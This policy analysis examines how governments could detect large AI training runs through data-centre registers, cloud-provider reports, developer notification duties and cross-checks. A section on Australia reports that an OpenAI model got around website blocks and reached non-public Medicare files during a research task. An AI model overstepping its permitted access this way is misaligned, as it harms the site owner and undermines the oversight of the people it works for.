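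The public could comment until 29 April 2024, but no final rule appears to have followed. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed but not enacted. President Trump removed the basis for the training reports when he revoked the 2023 order. The identity checks rested on an order from January 2021, so the department could in principle still finalise that part of the rule. The export rule that BIS issued in November 2026 doesn't fill the gap, because its licence requirement for cloud services excludes data centres in the United States.

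### One run, five companies

Several companies can each hold part of the information about a training run. Suppose a landlord owns a 30 MW data hall. A cloud company, the host, rents the hall and fills it with 12,000 Rubin chips leased from a finance company. The host rents the whole cluster to a reseller for 90 days, and the reseller rents it to an AI developer.

The developer spends 70 days training one model and 20 days on experiments. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the training run uses about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Grok 4's.

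| Company | What it could truthfully report | What it would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Address, the host's name, power supplied and when it rose or fell | Number of chips, the users and their purpose |
| Finance company | 12,000 Rubins leased to the host | Who uses them and for what, and perhaps where they are |
| Host | Address, chips, network layout, the reseller's name, 25.9 million chip-hours and signs of training | The developer's name and the exact size of the run |
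| Reseller | The developer's name, contract dates and chip-hours billed | Whether the developer is training a model, unless it asks, and perhaps the address |
| Developer | All five facts about the run | Nothing, though its plans may change |

The host could roughly estimate the size of the run. If it assumed 40% utilisation for the full 90 days, it would get about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 8-bit training or 1.5 × 10²⁶ for 16-bit. The first figure is too high because it includes the experiments, and the second is too low because it assumes the wrong precision. From either figure, the government would correctly conclude that a run above 10²⁶ FLOP was possible.

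The reports would also come at different times. The host and the reseller would know the dates as soon as they signed their contracts, perhaps months before the run. The landlord would notice the rise in power demand only when the developer started using the chips.

Most of the infrastructure laws described so far would require information from the landlord, which knows the least about the training run. Australia's proposed test for cloud providers, based on the size of their business, might also cover the host, but the register wouldn't automatically include its customers' chip-hours. The American proposal would have covered an American host, and would have required a report if the developer was foreign and the host or reseller knew enough about the developer's plans.

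The simplest improvement would be to require reports from both the host and the reseller, with a shared contract number so that officials could match them. The host would report the location and the number of chips, and the reseller would name the developer. The reseller should be able to report directly to the government, because it may fear that a host who knew the developer's name would steal its customer. If there were several resellers, each would have to identify the next one.

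### Customers' confidentiality

Providers generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission, unless they need to keep a cluster working or the law compels them. A rule requiring them to inspect code or training data would weaken that protection and expose a developer's most valuable secrets to another company's staff.

Reading a customer's code and data may also become technically impossible for the provider, because confidential computing uses hardware to protect them even while the chips are processing them. The provider still knows how many chips it has rented out, to whom and for how long. The same technology might eventually let a developer prove a specific fact, such as how much compute it used, without revealing anything else. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that nobody has fully tested this in commercial use.

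Privacy law is a smaller obstacle to reporting computing totals than to checking identities. The EU's data protection law covers information about people, so it usually wouldn't apply to a company's chip-hours, but the names of the company's owners and the internet addresses of its staff may be covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that its 2024 proposal was consistent with privacy laws, either because they didn't protect the information or because exemptions applied. European judges might have been harder to convince, since the EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

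Providers could avoid most of these problems by reporting only totals, such as each customer's chip-hours per month. They already have these figures for billing and could report them without looking at customers' work. But a total may not show whether the chips worked together. The 25.9 million chip-hours in the example could come from 12,000 chips training one model, or from 100 unconnected groups of 120 chips doing separate jobs.

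A more useful report would therefore add the type of chip, the largest number of them connected by a fast network, and the dates of the reservation. The provider usually knows all of these when it accepts the order. The government could then ask the customer whether it planned to train a model, and the provider could later check whether the pattern of use matched the answer. Neither step requires anyone to read the customer's code.

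These reports would still reveal commercial secrets. A rival that learned a developer had reserved 100,000 chips from March to June could guess when the developer's next model would be ready. The government could hide customers' names by collecting only a combined total for each provider or country, but it could then track only general trends, not individual runs. A better compromise is to limit which officials can see the names and exempt everyone below a high threshold, so that most businesses and universities never appear in a report.

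A rule based on customers' bills also needs a provision for companies that train on their own chips, because they may not bill themselves. Egan and Heim suggest that large companies could keep similar records of their internal use. Google, for example, could record which of its teams reserved which chips. But the government would then be relying on developers to report on themselves.

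## Which training runs would the rules miss?

Rules aimed at large data centres would miss few of the largest training runs within a country. But they would miss runs abroad and a growing number of smaller runs that produce nearly as capable models. Whether a rule covers a run depends on how companies divide ownership and computing, which country they train in, how they train, and how soon their reports are due.

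### Divided ownership and divided sites

A rule that applies to owners above a fixed percentage can miss a group of funds or affiliates that each hold less, unless the law adds their stakes together. One model is the US export control rule that BIS issued in 2025, which extended restrictions on blacklisted foreign companies to businesses they own at least half of. According to Kharon, a firm that researches corporate ownership, the rule counts both direct and indirect stakes and adds up those of different blacklisted owners. If three blacklisted companies held 20%, 20% and 15% of a data centre operator, the rule would cover the operator. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) then suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and the suspension could be extended.

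BIS can add up stakes fairly easily because it has a list of the owners whose stakes count. A register of training sites would have to define which investors act together, such as funds with the same manager. A poor definition could hide who controls a leading developer's campus, but it would rarely hide the campus itself, because the operator has to register regardless of who owns it.

Size thresholds have a similar weakness, because a developer could split a run across sites that each fall below the threshold. The Australian and British proposals count neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they run as a unit, but not sites in different cities. By the earlier arithmetic, a developer using NVIDIA's Rubin chips would need about 75 MW to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the likely size of today's largest, in nine months. Three sites below a 30 MW threshold could supply that much power,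 but it would take more than 75 sites below a 1 MW threshold. A low threshold prevents most splitting by itself, but it also adds many irrelevant entries.

The leading developers' campuses are far above both thresholds, so this gap mostly concerns smaller or covert actors. A regulator could close much of it by counting together all the sites that a company and its affiliates own or rent. The separate US rule on renting chips remotely, in force since 19 November 2026, already adds up the computing power of overseas data centres that work as a unit.

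Jobs that a customer divides among cloud providers are harder to add up. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call dividing jobs this way "compute structuring" and warn that it will be hard to detect unless providers share information. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Using several providers is also normal. Anthropic, for example, uses sites belonging to both Amazon and SpaceXAI. A regulator therefore needs a way to add up a customer's computing use across providers without treating everyone who uses more than one as suspicious.

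### How banks deal with splitting

American banks have faced the same problem for decades. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Since 1987 they have had to add up transactions that they know are by or for the same person on the same day, even at different branches. Splitting transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, is a crime, and banks must file a separate report on customers they suspect of it.

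FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) counts about 1.3 million suspicious activity filings in one year that mentioned structuring. Banks evidently notice a lot of apparent transaction splitting, but nobody knows how much they miss.

The aggregation rule works rather badly. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, found through interviews that banks interpreted it differently. Some recorded who made every cash transaction, one large bank did so only from $500, and three others only from $10,000. One large bank had seen reports with more than 750 parties, which it split by region before filing, and investigators complained that large combined reports could mix unrelated payments. Law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's main portal to look up only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023.

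Reports based on suspicion start many more investigations than cash reports do. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), institutions filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year. Tax investigators opened 11.7% of their criminal cases because of a filing. Of those cases, 89% began with a suspicious activity report and 9% with a cash report, so cash reports started about 1% of all cases. Cash reports were more useful as background, since the main suspect appeared in one in two-thirds of the cases.

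Punishing structuring has also hurt innocent people. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspectorate, examined 278 cases in which the source of the money was known. In 91% of them the money was legal, and many of the owners ran businesses such as restaurants and petrol stations. Agents usually relied on the pattern of deposits and didn't ask for an explanation before seizing the money. An anti-avoidance clause for computing should therefore let a regulator add up the parts of a divided job and ask about them, but reserve penalties for deliberate concealment.

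Aggregation should work better for computing than for cash. FinCEN receives reports from about 335,000 institutions and other filers, but only a small number of providers can rent a large cluster to a frontier developer. Someone with $50,000 in cash can deposit it at several banks in an afternoon, whereas a developer needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a regulator could add up its use over a whole year. The regulator would have to do this itself rather than rely on providers to share information. Banks are allowed to share their suspicions with each other, but only about 7,200 institutions have registered to do so.

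The $10,000 threshold also shows the risk of leaving a number unadjusted. The Treasury set it in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, which would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023. GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have led to at least 90% fewer cash reports each year since 2014. In July, members of Congress were still asking for an increase (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

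FinCEN can lower its threshold for reporting cash transactions where it sees a particular risk. PolicyRisk, which summarises federal rules, describes an order that made money services businesses in parts of the southwest border region report cash transactions of $1,000 or more from March to September 2026. A compute regulator could use a similar power to lower its threshold for certain providers for a few months if it suspected splitting.

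### Runs in other countries

A register of buildings covers only domestic sites. For Australia, the UK and most of the EU, this would be a large gap even if no developer moved to avoid a rule, because most of the largest training sites are in the United States.

Reporting duties alone probably won't drive many leading developers abroad, because developers choose sites mainly for power, chips and money. BIS's 2024 proposal would have taken each company only a few hundred hours of paperwork a year. A company that a government is trying to keep away from advanced chips has a much stronger reason to train abroad.

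After BIS stopped enforcing the US AI diffusion rule in May 2025, it was unclear whether an older licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) relayed Reuters reporting on whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to get high-end chips without licences. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still covered these subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

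A duty attached to a company, unlike one attached to a building, can therefore still apply when the company operates abroad. BIS's 2024 reporting proposal would have covered American developers' foreign branches in the same way. Attaching duties to companies is less useful to Australia, which has few if any frontier developers of its own.

Allies could fill some of the gap by sharing what they collect. Financial intelligence units already do this through the Egmont Group, which has 182 members. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN, the US unit, received 1,131 requests from foreign units and sent 1,115 responses, and foreign units volunteered information 888 times. These exchanges are possible because each member has a national unit that gathers financial reports. Governments don't yet collect comparable facts about computing. The EU asks for a site's IT power, Australia asks mainly about ownership,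 and the United States has no register.

Even a good sharing arrangement would not cover countries that didn't join. The US government can learn little from export controls about a Chinese site full of Huawei chips, so it would have to rely on satellites and intelligence.

### Training across distant sites

The largest developers have begun to spread single training runs over several data centres, mainly because enough land and power are hard to find in one place. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fibre network that lets sites in different states work on one job. The first two sites are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*.

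Developers usually split a run across sites by giving each site its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. The sites regularly exchange updates to keep the copies synchronised. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a 10 GW run spread over 23 American sites on a 4,800 km network. The network would cost about $410 million to build, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres, and exchanging data would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses until they run out of suitable places.

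Each of the 23 sites would draw at least 300 MW, so every register discussed so far that uses a megawatt threshold would list them all. But an official who treated each site as a separate cluster would underestimate the run's size by a factor of 23 on average. For the largest developers, distributed training therefore mainly hides how large a run is. Officials could find out more by asking operators which other sites they have dedicated links to.

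Training across several sites could also work over slower links. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains by itself for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) across four American regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. Models trained this way scored 64.1% on average in tests, against 64.4% with conventional training.

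The 2023 US executive order counted machines as one cluster only if they were in the same data centre and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. Google's four regions would have met neither condition. The 2024 proposal dropped the first condition but raised the minimum speed to 300 gigabits per second. A better definition would cover all the chips that a developer uses to train one model, wherever they are and however they are linked.

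Google hasn't shown that the method works at frontier scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, simulates failures among up to 2.4 million chips, but its real experiments used thousands.

Volunteers and small companies can use similar methods to train a model over the ordinary internet, with no large site for a government to register. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest such run at the time, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. This took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

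Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At that rate, decentralized runs would pass 10²⁶ FLOP around the start of 2028, but they would need several more years to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, because volunteers would have to contribute an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed only about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. Kryś and colleagues also expect the big cloud companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any useful method the volunteers invent.

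### Smaller runs and reused models

A fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of capable models even if no one tries to avoid it, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability each year. It also produces more reports as runs above 10²⁶ FLOP become common. Raising the threshold would reduce the paperwork but miss more capable models. It would be better to have two thresholds, a low one that requires a brief notice and a higher one, revised every year, that triggers detailed questions.

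Developers can also start from a finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning, or training an existing model further to adapt it, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that would take less than four hours at a 30 MW site full of Rubins. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines such gaps under the 2023 order and the EU's AI Act, and recommends changes to make thresholds harder to get around.

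The rules could catch more training runs by counting all the compute that has gone into a model, including what an earlier developer used. But a university that slightly adapted a large open model would then have to report it. To exempt such cases, the rules would also need to set a minimum amount of new compute, and developers who added less would still go unreported.

Reinforcement learning makes it more important which training a rule counts. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that further training drove 18 months of improvement. If so, a rule that counted only initial training would have treated them all as one model. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than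 for the model's initial training.

Reinforcement learning is also easy to spread across distant computers, because they can generate answers using a slightly outdated copy of the model. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model, according to Epoch AI. An official who counted only the machines updating the model would have missed 80% of the compute.

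Developers can probably take this only so far. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's test results that a developer needs about 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more when the model answers. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this approach to come from letting models think longer.

A rule about training doesn't cover that thinking time. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that they all depend on training compute, and none on the compute used to run a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that more thinking time could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. It adds that many current techniques stop helping at some point, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might be unable to use most of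 it. As one fix, it considers a second, lower threshold for some systems.

The shift toward reinforcement learning and long thinking makes little difference to whether a government knows about leading developers' sites, because both need a great many chips. It matters more for smaller developers, which can build on other companies' models and may never do a large training run themselves.

### Runs that end before the report is due

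Most registers record changes after they happen, so even one of the largest training runs could finish before the register is updated. A 1.4 GW site full of Rubin chips could complete 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 15 days, half of the 30 days that Australia allows for reporting a change. Microsoft expects its linked sites to finish jobs in weeks that would otherwise take several months.

But developers have so far been making their largest runs longer. Epoch AI expects these runs to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. Quarterly reports can miss a one-month run, but they would reveal a nine-month run while it was still under way.

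This gap affects every developer, and legislators can close much of it by making the duty to report begin when a customer signs a contract for a cluster or when the chips arrive. A short run would then be no harder to catch than a long one. But a developer that already owns its cluster can start another run without signing or buying anything, and only the developer can give notice of that run.

### Checking reports against chips and power

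Governments could check what operators report against records that other companies keep. If chip sellers reported how many chips they delivered to a country and operators reported how many they had installed there, officials could investigate any difference. They could also compare operators' reports with utilities' lists of large customers. A site that generates its own power might not appear on those lists, but it would still need fuel and usually an air quality permit.

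These checks would work well for the largest runs. Completing 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in nine months takes about 31,000 Rubins, which are as fast as 270,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in December 2025, so the run would need 1.7% of the world total and a much larger share of what most countries have. But a 10²⁶ FLOP run over the same period takes only about 600 Rubins and 1.5 MW. Resales, spare parts and broken machines could easily make a country's records wrong by more than 600 chips.

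With all these fixes in place, a known developer could hardly carry out one of the largest runs in a participating country without officials knowing the site, its owner and its approximate capacity. The rules would still miss runs in countries outside the arrangement, which is a serious gap, although satellites would reveal the biggest sites.

The other serious gap would be smaller runs, and it will widen as algorithms improve and developers reuse stronger models. A government could keep lowering its threshold, but it would soon be collecting reports from ordinary businesses and universities. To learn about the models that small runs produce, it would have to test what they can do, which is usually possible only after training ends.

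## Would duties on AI developers give earlier or better information?

A developer knows all five facts about a training run, most of them before the run starts, so a government could learn more from developers than from landlords. Few laws make use of this. The EU's AI Act requires a notice that can arrive before training begins. American states ask developers mainly about safety practices, finished models and accidents, and the duties Australia announced in November 2026 are much the same. Infrastructure data is still useful for checking what developers report and for finding those that report nothing.

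### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission can also add a model that used less compute, and can change the threshold.

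Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Early notice depends on the second trigger. Suppose a developer trains a 10²⁶ FLOP model at a 30 MW site full of NVIDIA's Rubin chips. By the earlier arithmetic, the run passes 10²⁵ FLOP after 33 hours and ends after 14 days. If the two weeks started only when the run passed the threshold, the notice would be due more than a day after training ends.

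Developers reserve computing power before a run, so they can usually tell beforehand that it will pass the threshold. The Act's preamble makes this point, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines say a developer should estimate a model's training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the two weeks for notifying the Commission start then. The Commission should therefore hear about most large runs before they start or within two weeks of starting. It may not get much more warning, because a developer can argue that it doesn't "know" about a run it might still cancel. The revoked American scheme would have given more warning, since it covered plans for the next six months.

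The guidelines let a developer estimate compute from its chips, as an official would for a site, or from the size of the model and its training data. Either estimate should be within about 30% of the true figure, far closer than an official could get from megawatts alone.

The notice has large gaps, however. It covers only models that a developer intends to put on the EU market, wherever the developer trains them. A company that trains a model for its own research, or releases it only in the United States, doesn't have to notify the Commission. Developers also don't have to say where the computers are. The technical documentation that the Commission can request includes training compute, training time and energy use, but the Act's list doesn't mention the site.

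A developer may also need to send only one notice for several generations of a product, because the guidelines treat everything a company later builds on the same large initial training run as part of the same model. If OpenAI's models from o1 to the GPT-5 series shared a base model, a single notice could have covered them all. Another company that modifies the model counts as a new provider only if it uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original.

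The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is now very low for finding frontier runs. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP lasting nine months passes it in the first 13 hours, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025. A low compute threshold is less of a problem than a low megawatt threshold would be, because each notice includes the size of the run and officials can sort the notices accordingly.

### A year without fines

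The duty to notify took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained most of its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce a risk and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with the tens of thousands of dollars that an Australian company risks by missing a registration deadline.

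During the first year, the Commission relied largely on cooperation. Most of the leading Western developers signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they also show the Commission how they assess and manage serious risks. Meta declined, but the duty to notify still applies to it. Outsiders can't easily judge how promptly companies sent their notices, because the notices are confidential. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the date it learned of each one.

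A fine only deters a company from failing to notify the Commission if the company expects to be found out. The Commission can classify a model itself if it discovers such a failure, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to suspicious cases. But the panel will find it much easier to spot a model that people are already using than one still in training. The EU's energy register could provide earlier leads if energy officials were free to share its figures.

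### What American states learn

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a run in which it intends to use that much compute. The law doesn't require a notice at that point, although the start of the run would have been an excellent trigger for one.

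Instead, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on its uses and the results of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger. Readers of the release report can infer that the model used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the report doesn't have to give the actual figure, the training dates or the site.

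SB 53's most useful provision for getting information early requires large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Officials may therefore learn about a powerful model before the public does. But by then the developer can already use the model, so the main training run is probably over.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but they have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The state has already opened registration for these companies. The resulting list should be short, and it should be useful because it identifies developers directly, whereas an asset register lists buildings and officials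 have to work out who uses them.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's records could notice that the company had described a training run misleadingly, but an annual audit might come many months after the run ended. California and New York don't require notice before training, and the published summaries of Illinois's law don't mention this requirement.

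The revenue threshold could also exclude a well-funded company with almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. Such a company could pay for a frontier run. In California it would still have some duties as a smaller frontier developer, but it wouldn't have to publish a framework or send summaries about its internal models. Its computing supplier would know about it much sooner. In 2025, Google announced that Safe Superintelligence would use its chips, so Google's records would show how many the company had reserved and for how long.

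### Federal access before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

That month's events made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that, regardless of the order's wording, the result works like a licensing system.

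Access to a finished model lets officials test what it can do, even if the training run was small. But access 30 days before release comes late. The developer may have finished training months earlier and used the model internally since then, or it may never release the model.

The threat of export controls may still bring earlier information indirectly. A company that has had to withdraw a model for 19 days has good reason to tell officials about the next one well in advance. Those conversations depend on who holds office and what the company thinks those officials want to hear, and nobody outside can check what is said. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the government wouldn't disclose how the framework operates. The arrangement also doesn't give Australia or the UK any right to the same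 information, although the developers they worry about are mostly American.

### The Medicare incident

Australia's approach changed after an incident that its infrastructure laws would probably not have revealed. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the model got around blocks on a website with statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance system, and reached non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model obtained no personal details. The files contained aggregated data, which the government has since published.

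OpenAI told the government only in September, about three months later. The company apologised for the breach and its slow response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It was not clear whether the model's actions had broken any Australian law.

A perfect register of Australian data centres might not have helped, because a model can reach an Australian website from a computer in any country. The California law might not have helped either. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer. A model reading unpublished health statistics probably wouldn't qualify, and any report would have gone to California officials instead of Australian ones.

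PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, commissioned by the government and published in November, concluded that developers have "the greatest visibility" of their models' capabilities, behaviour and emerging risks, which supports the argument for asking them. But it also found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. OpenAI had shared too little information and shared it too late, even though it had business interests in Australia and wanted good relations with the government.

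The review adds that even the developers don't yet know the full extent of the risks. This limits what any reporting duty can achieve, but more for some facts than for others. A developer almost certainly knows that it is using 50,000 chips for three months, but it may not know that its model has gained access to someone else's website. Duties to report training are therefore easier to comply with and to enforce than duties to report misbehaviour by models.

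Officials also had trouble using the information once they had it. OpenAI first disclosed the breach to Services Australia, the agency affected. According to PM&C, officials weren't sure how novel the incident was, so the government as a whole didn't consider its wider implications early on. The government had designed its procedures for malicious cyber attacks. Most of the infrastructure laws would send notice of a planned training run to an office that deals with power cuts or property deals, where officials could also be slow to consider the wider implications.

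### Australia's two sets of rules

Australia was already planning new rules for AI before it learned of the breach. In *AI in Australia's interests* (July 2026), Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced national standards for large data centres and AI training, which they expected Parliament to pass early in 2027. They also set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. The September consultation proposed requirements for data centres and separate conditions for the companies that train models.

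*Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026) describes requirements that depend on a data center's size. Sites of 30–100 MW would face lighter rules, mainly about energy and water. Sites above 100 MW, and companies whose sites total 150 MW, would face additional duties on community engagement and workforce training. Applying the company-wide threshold requires somebody to add up a company's sites. A regulator that already did this for energy policy would find it easier to notice a training run spread across several of them.

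These rules could produce good data on power use as a by-product. According to International Business Times, operators would have to pay for enough new renewable electricity to cover their demand and reduce consumption when the grid is under stress. An official can't enforce either duty without knowing how much power a site uses, probably at short intervals. Whether a site can cut power quickly also depends on what its computers are doing. A developer can pause a training run and resume from a saved copy more easily than a company can pause a service that answers users' questions. An operator explaining how it would reduce its load might therefore have to find out whether its tenants train models.

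The conditions for AI training concern the developer. PM&C's consultation paper groups them under security and safety, investment in local skills and research, and support for creative and media workers. According to Mills, companies doing frontier training in Australia could have to meet minimum security and safety standards and report incidents.

None of these is a duty to announce a training run, but the government can't apply conditions to training without knowing who is doing it. How early it finds out depends largely on when a company has to show that it complies. International Business Times refers to organisations "authorized" to carry out large-scale training. If the final law requires approval before a company trains its first large model in Australia, officials would learn early from the application who the developer is and what it plans. If a company has to meet the standards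 but doesn't have to apply for approval, officials may learn about the training only after an incident.

On 10 November, Albanese announced a further set of duties and a regulator to enforce them. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* places them within the same legislation as the standards. EconoTimes lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

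- maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- keep up with the standards as technology changes

The first duty comes closest to covering a training run, because "development" includes training. A regulator checking those controls could ask where a developer stores its unfinished models and who can reach the computers. It would learn where the site is, and would almost certainly learn that a run was under way. But it would have to know which companies to inspect, and the announcement didn't include a duty to register or give notice before training.

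The government also hasn't given a compute threshold. It defines frontier AI as the most advanced models of the day, which won't become outdated the way a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has. But this definition works badly as a trigger for early notice, because a developer can't be sure how its model will compare with rivals' models until it has trained and tested it. A developer can plan how much compute it will use, so if the regulator set a compute threshold and updated it every year, companies would know in advance whether they had to report. The general definition could then cover models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable.

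Many details remain open. ABC News reports that the government hasn't set the size of the penalties, and in November it gave no date for introducing the bill. Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was due to report by 30 November, early enough to influence the bill's text. The government has also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One, Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) notes, is to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions), so accepting it commits the government only to considering the requirement.

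The main duties on developers compare as follows.

| Duty | What triggers a report | Before training? | Size of the run | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act notice | A model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP | Often possible | Estimated compute | Not required |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mainly safety plans, releases and incidents | No known duty | At most, that it passed a threshold | Not required |
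| US access before release | A planned release | No | Only if officials ask | Only if officials ask |
| Australia's six duties, as announced | Incidents and publication of frameworks | No | Not specified | Not specified |
| Australia's conditions for training | Not yet settled | Yes, if companies need approval first | Not specified | Probably, if they need approval |

### A permit for training

Governments could also get early notice by offering developers something they want. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes a permit for companies that train AI in Australia. A company would pay a fee, comply with the data centre expectations and let Australian rights holders opt out. In return, it would get legal certainty that its training didn't infringe copyright, and help connecting new sites to power sooner.

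The proposal to pay writers and musicians would also work well as an early warning system. Developers would have to apply for its protection before training, and they could be required to state the site, planned compute and expected dates. Companies usually fill in a form more carefully when they need a decision than when they only fear a fine. Anthropic has asked the Australian government for clarity on copyright, so it would have an obvious reason to apply.

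The permit wouldn't cover every developer. One that used only licensed or synthetic data might not need it, nor would one that trained in another country. A company that thought the fee was too high could train elsewhere, and Australia would lose information about the run. A permit would therefore work best alongside a simple duty to notify, which would also cover companies that had no use for the legal protection.

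### Checking developers against buildings

There are strong reasons to rely on developers. There are few of them, they already have the information, and a duty on a company can cover training runs at small sites, at several sites or abroad. It also avoids burdening hundreds of ordinary data centres. Under the Australian proposal, a 29 MW site would fall just below the threshold for buildings, but a duty on the developer would cover a run there if that duty were defined by the model rather than the site.

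The case against developer duties is that developers report on themselves. A developer may interpret a vague rule in its own favour, forget to update a notice, or decide that secrecy is worth the risk of a fine. A company the government has never heard of may not report at all. Infrastructure records help because they come from other parties. To hide a run completely, a developer would also need its landlord, cloud provider and chip supplier to stay silent.

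But the comparison works better for some falsehoods than for others. Suppose a developer reports a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its cloud provider reports reserving 40,000 linked Rubin chips for the developer for 90 days. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 11 times as many as the developer declared. The developer may be hiding a much larger run, or it may have used the remaining capacity for experiments and serving users, which would be normal. Officials would have a reason to ask questions, but no proof that the developer's report was false.

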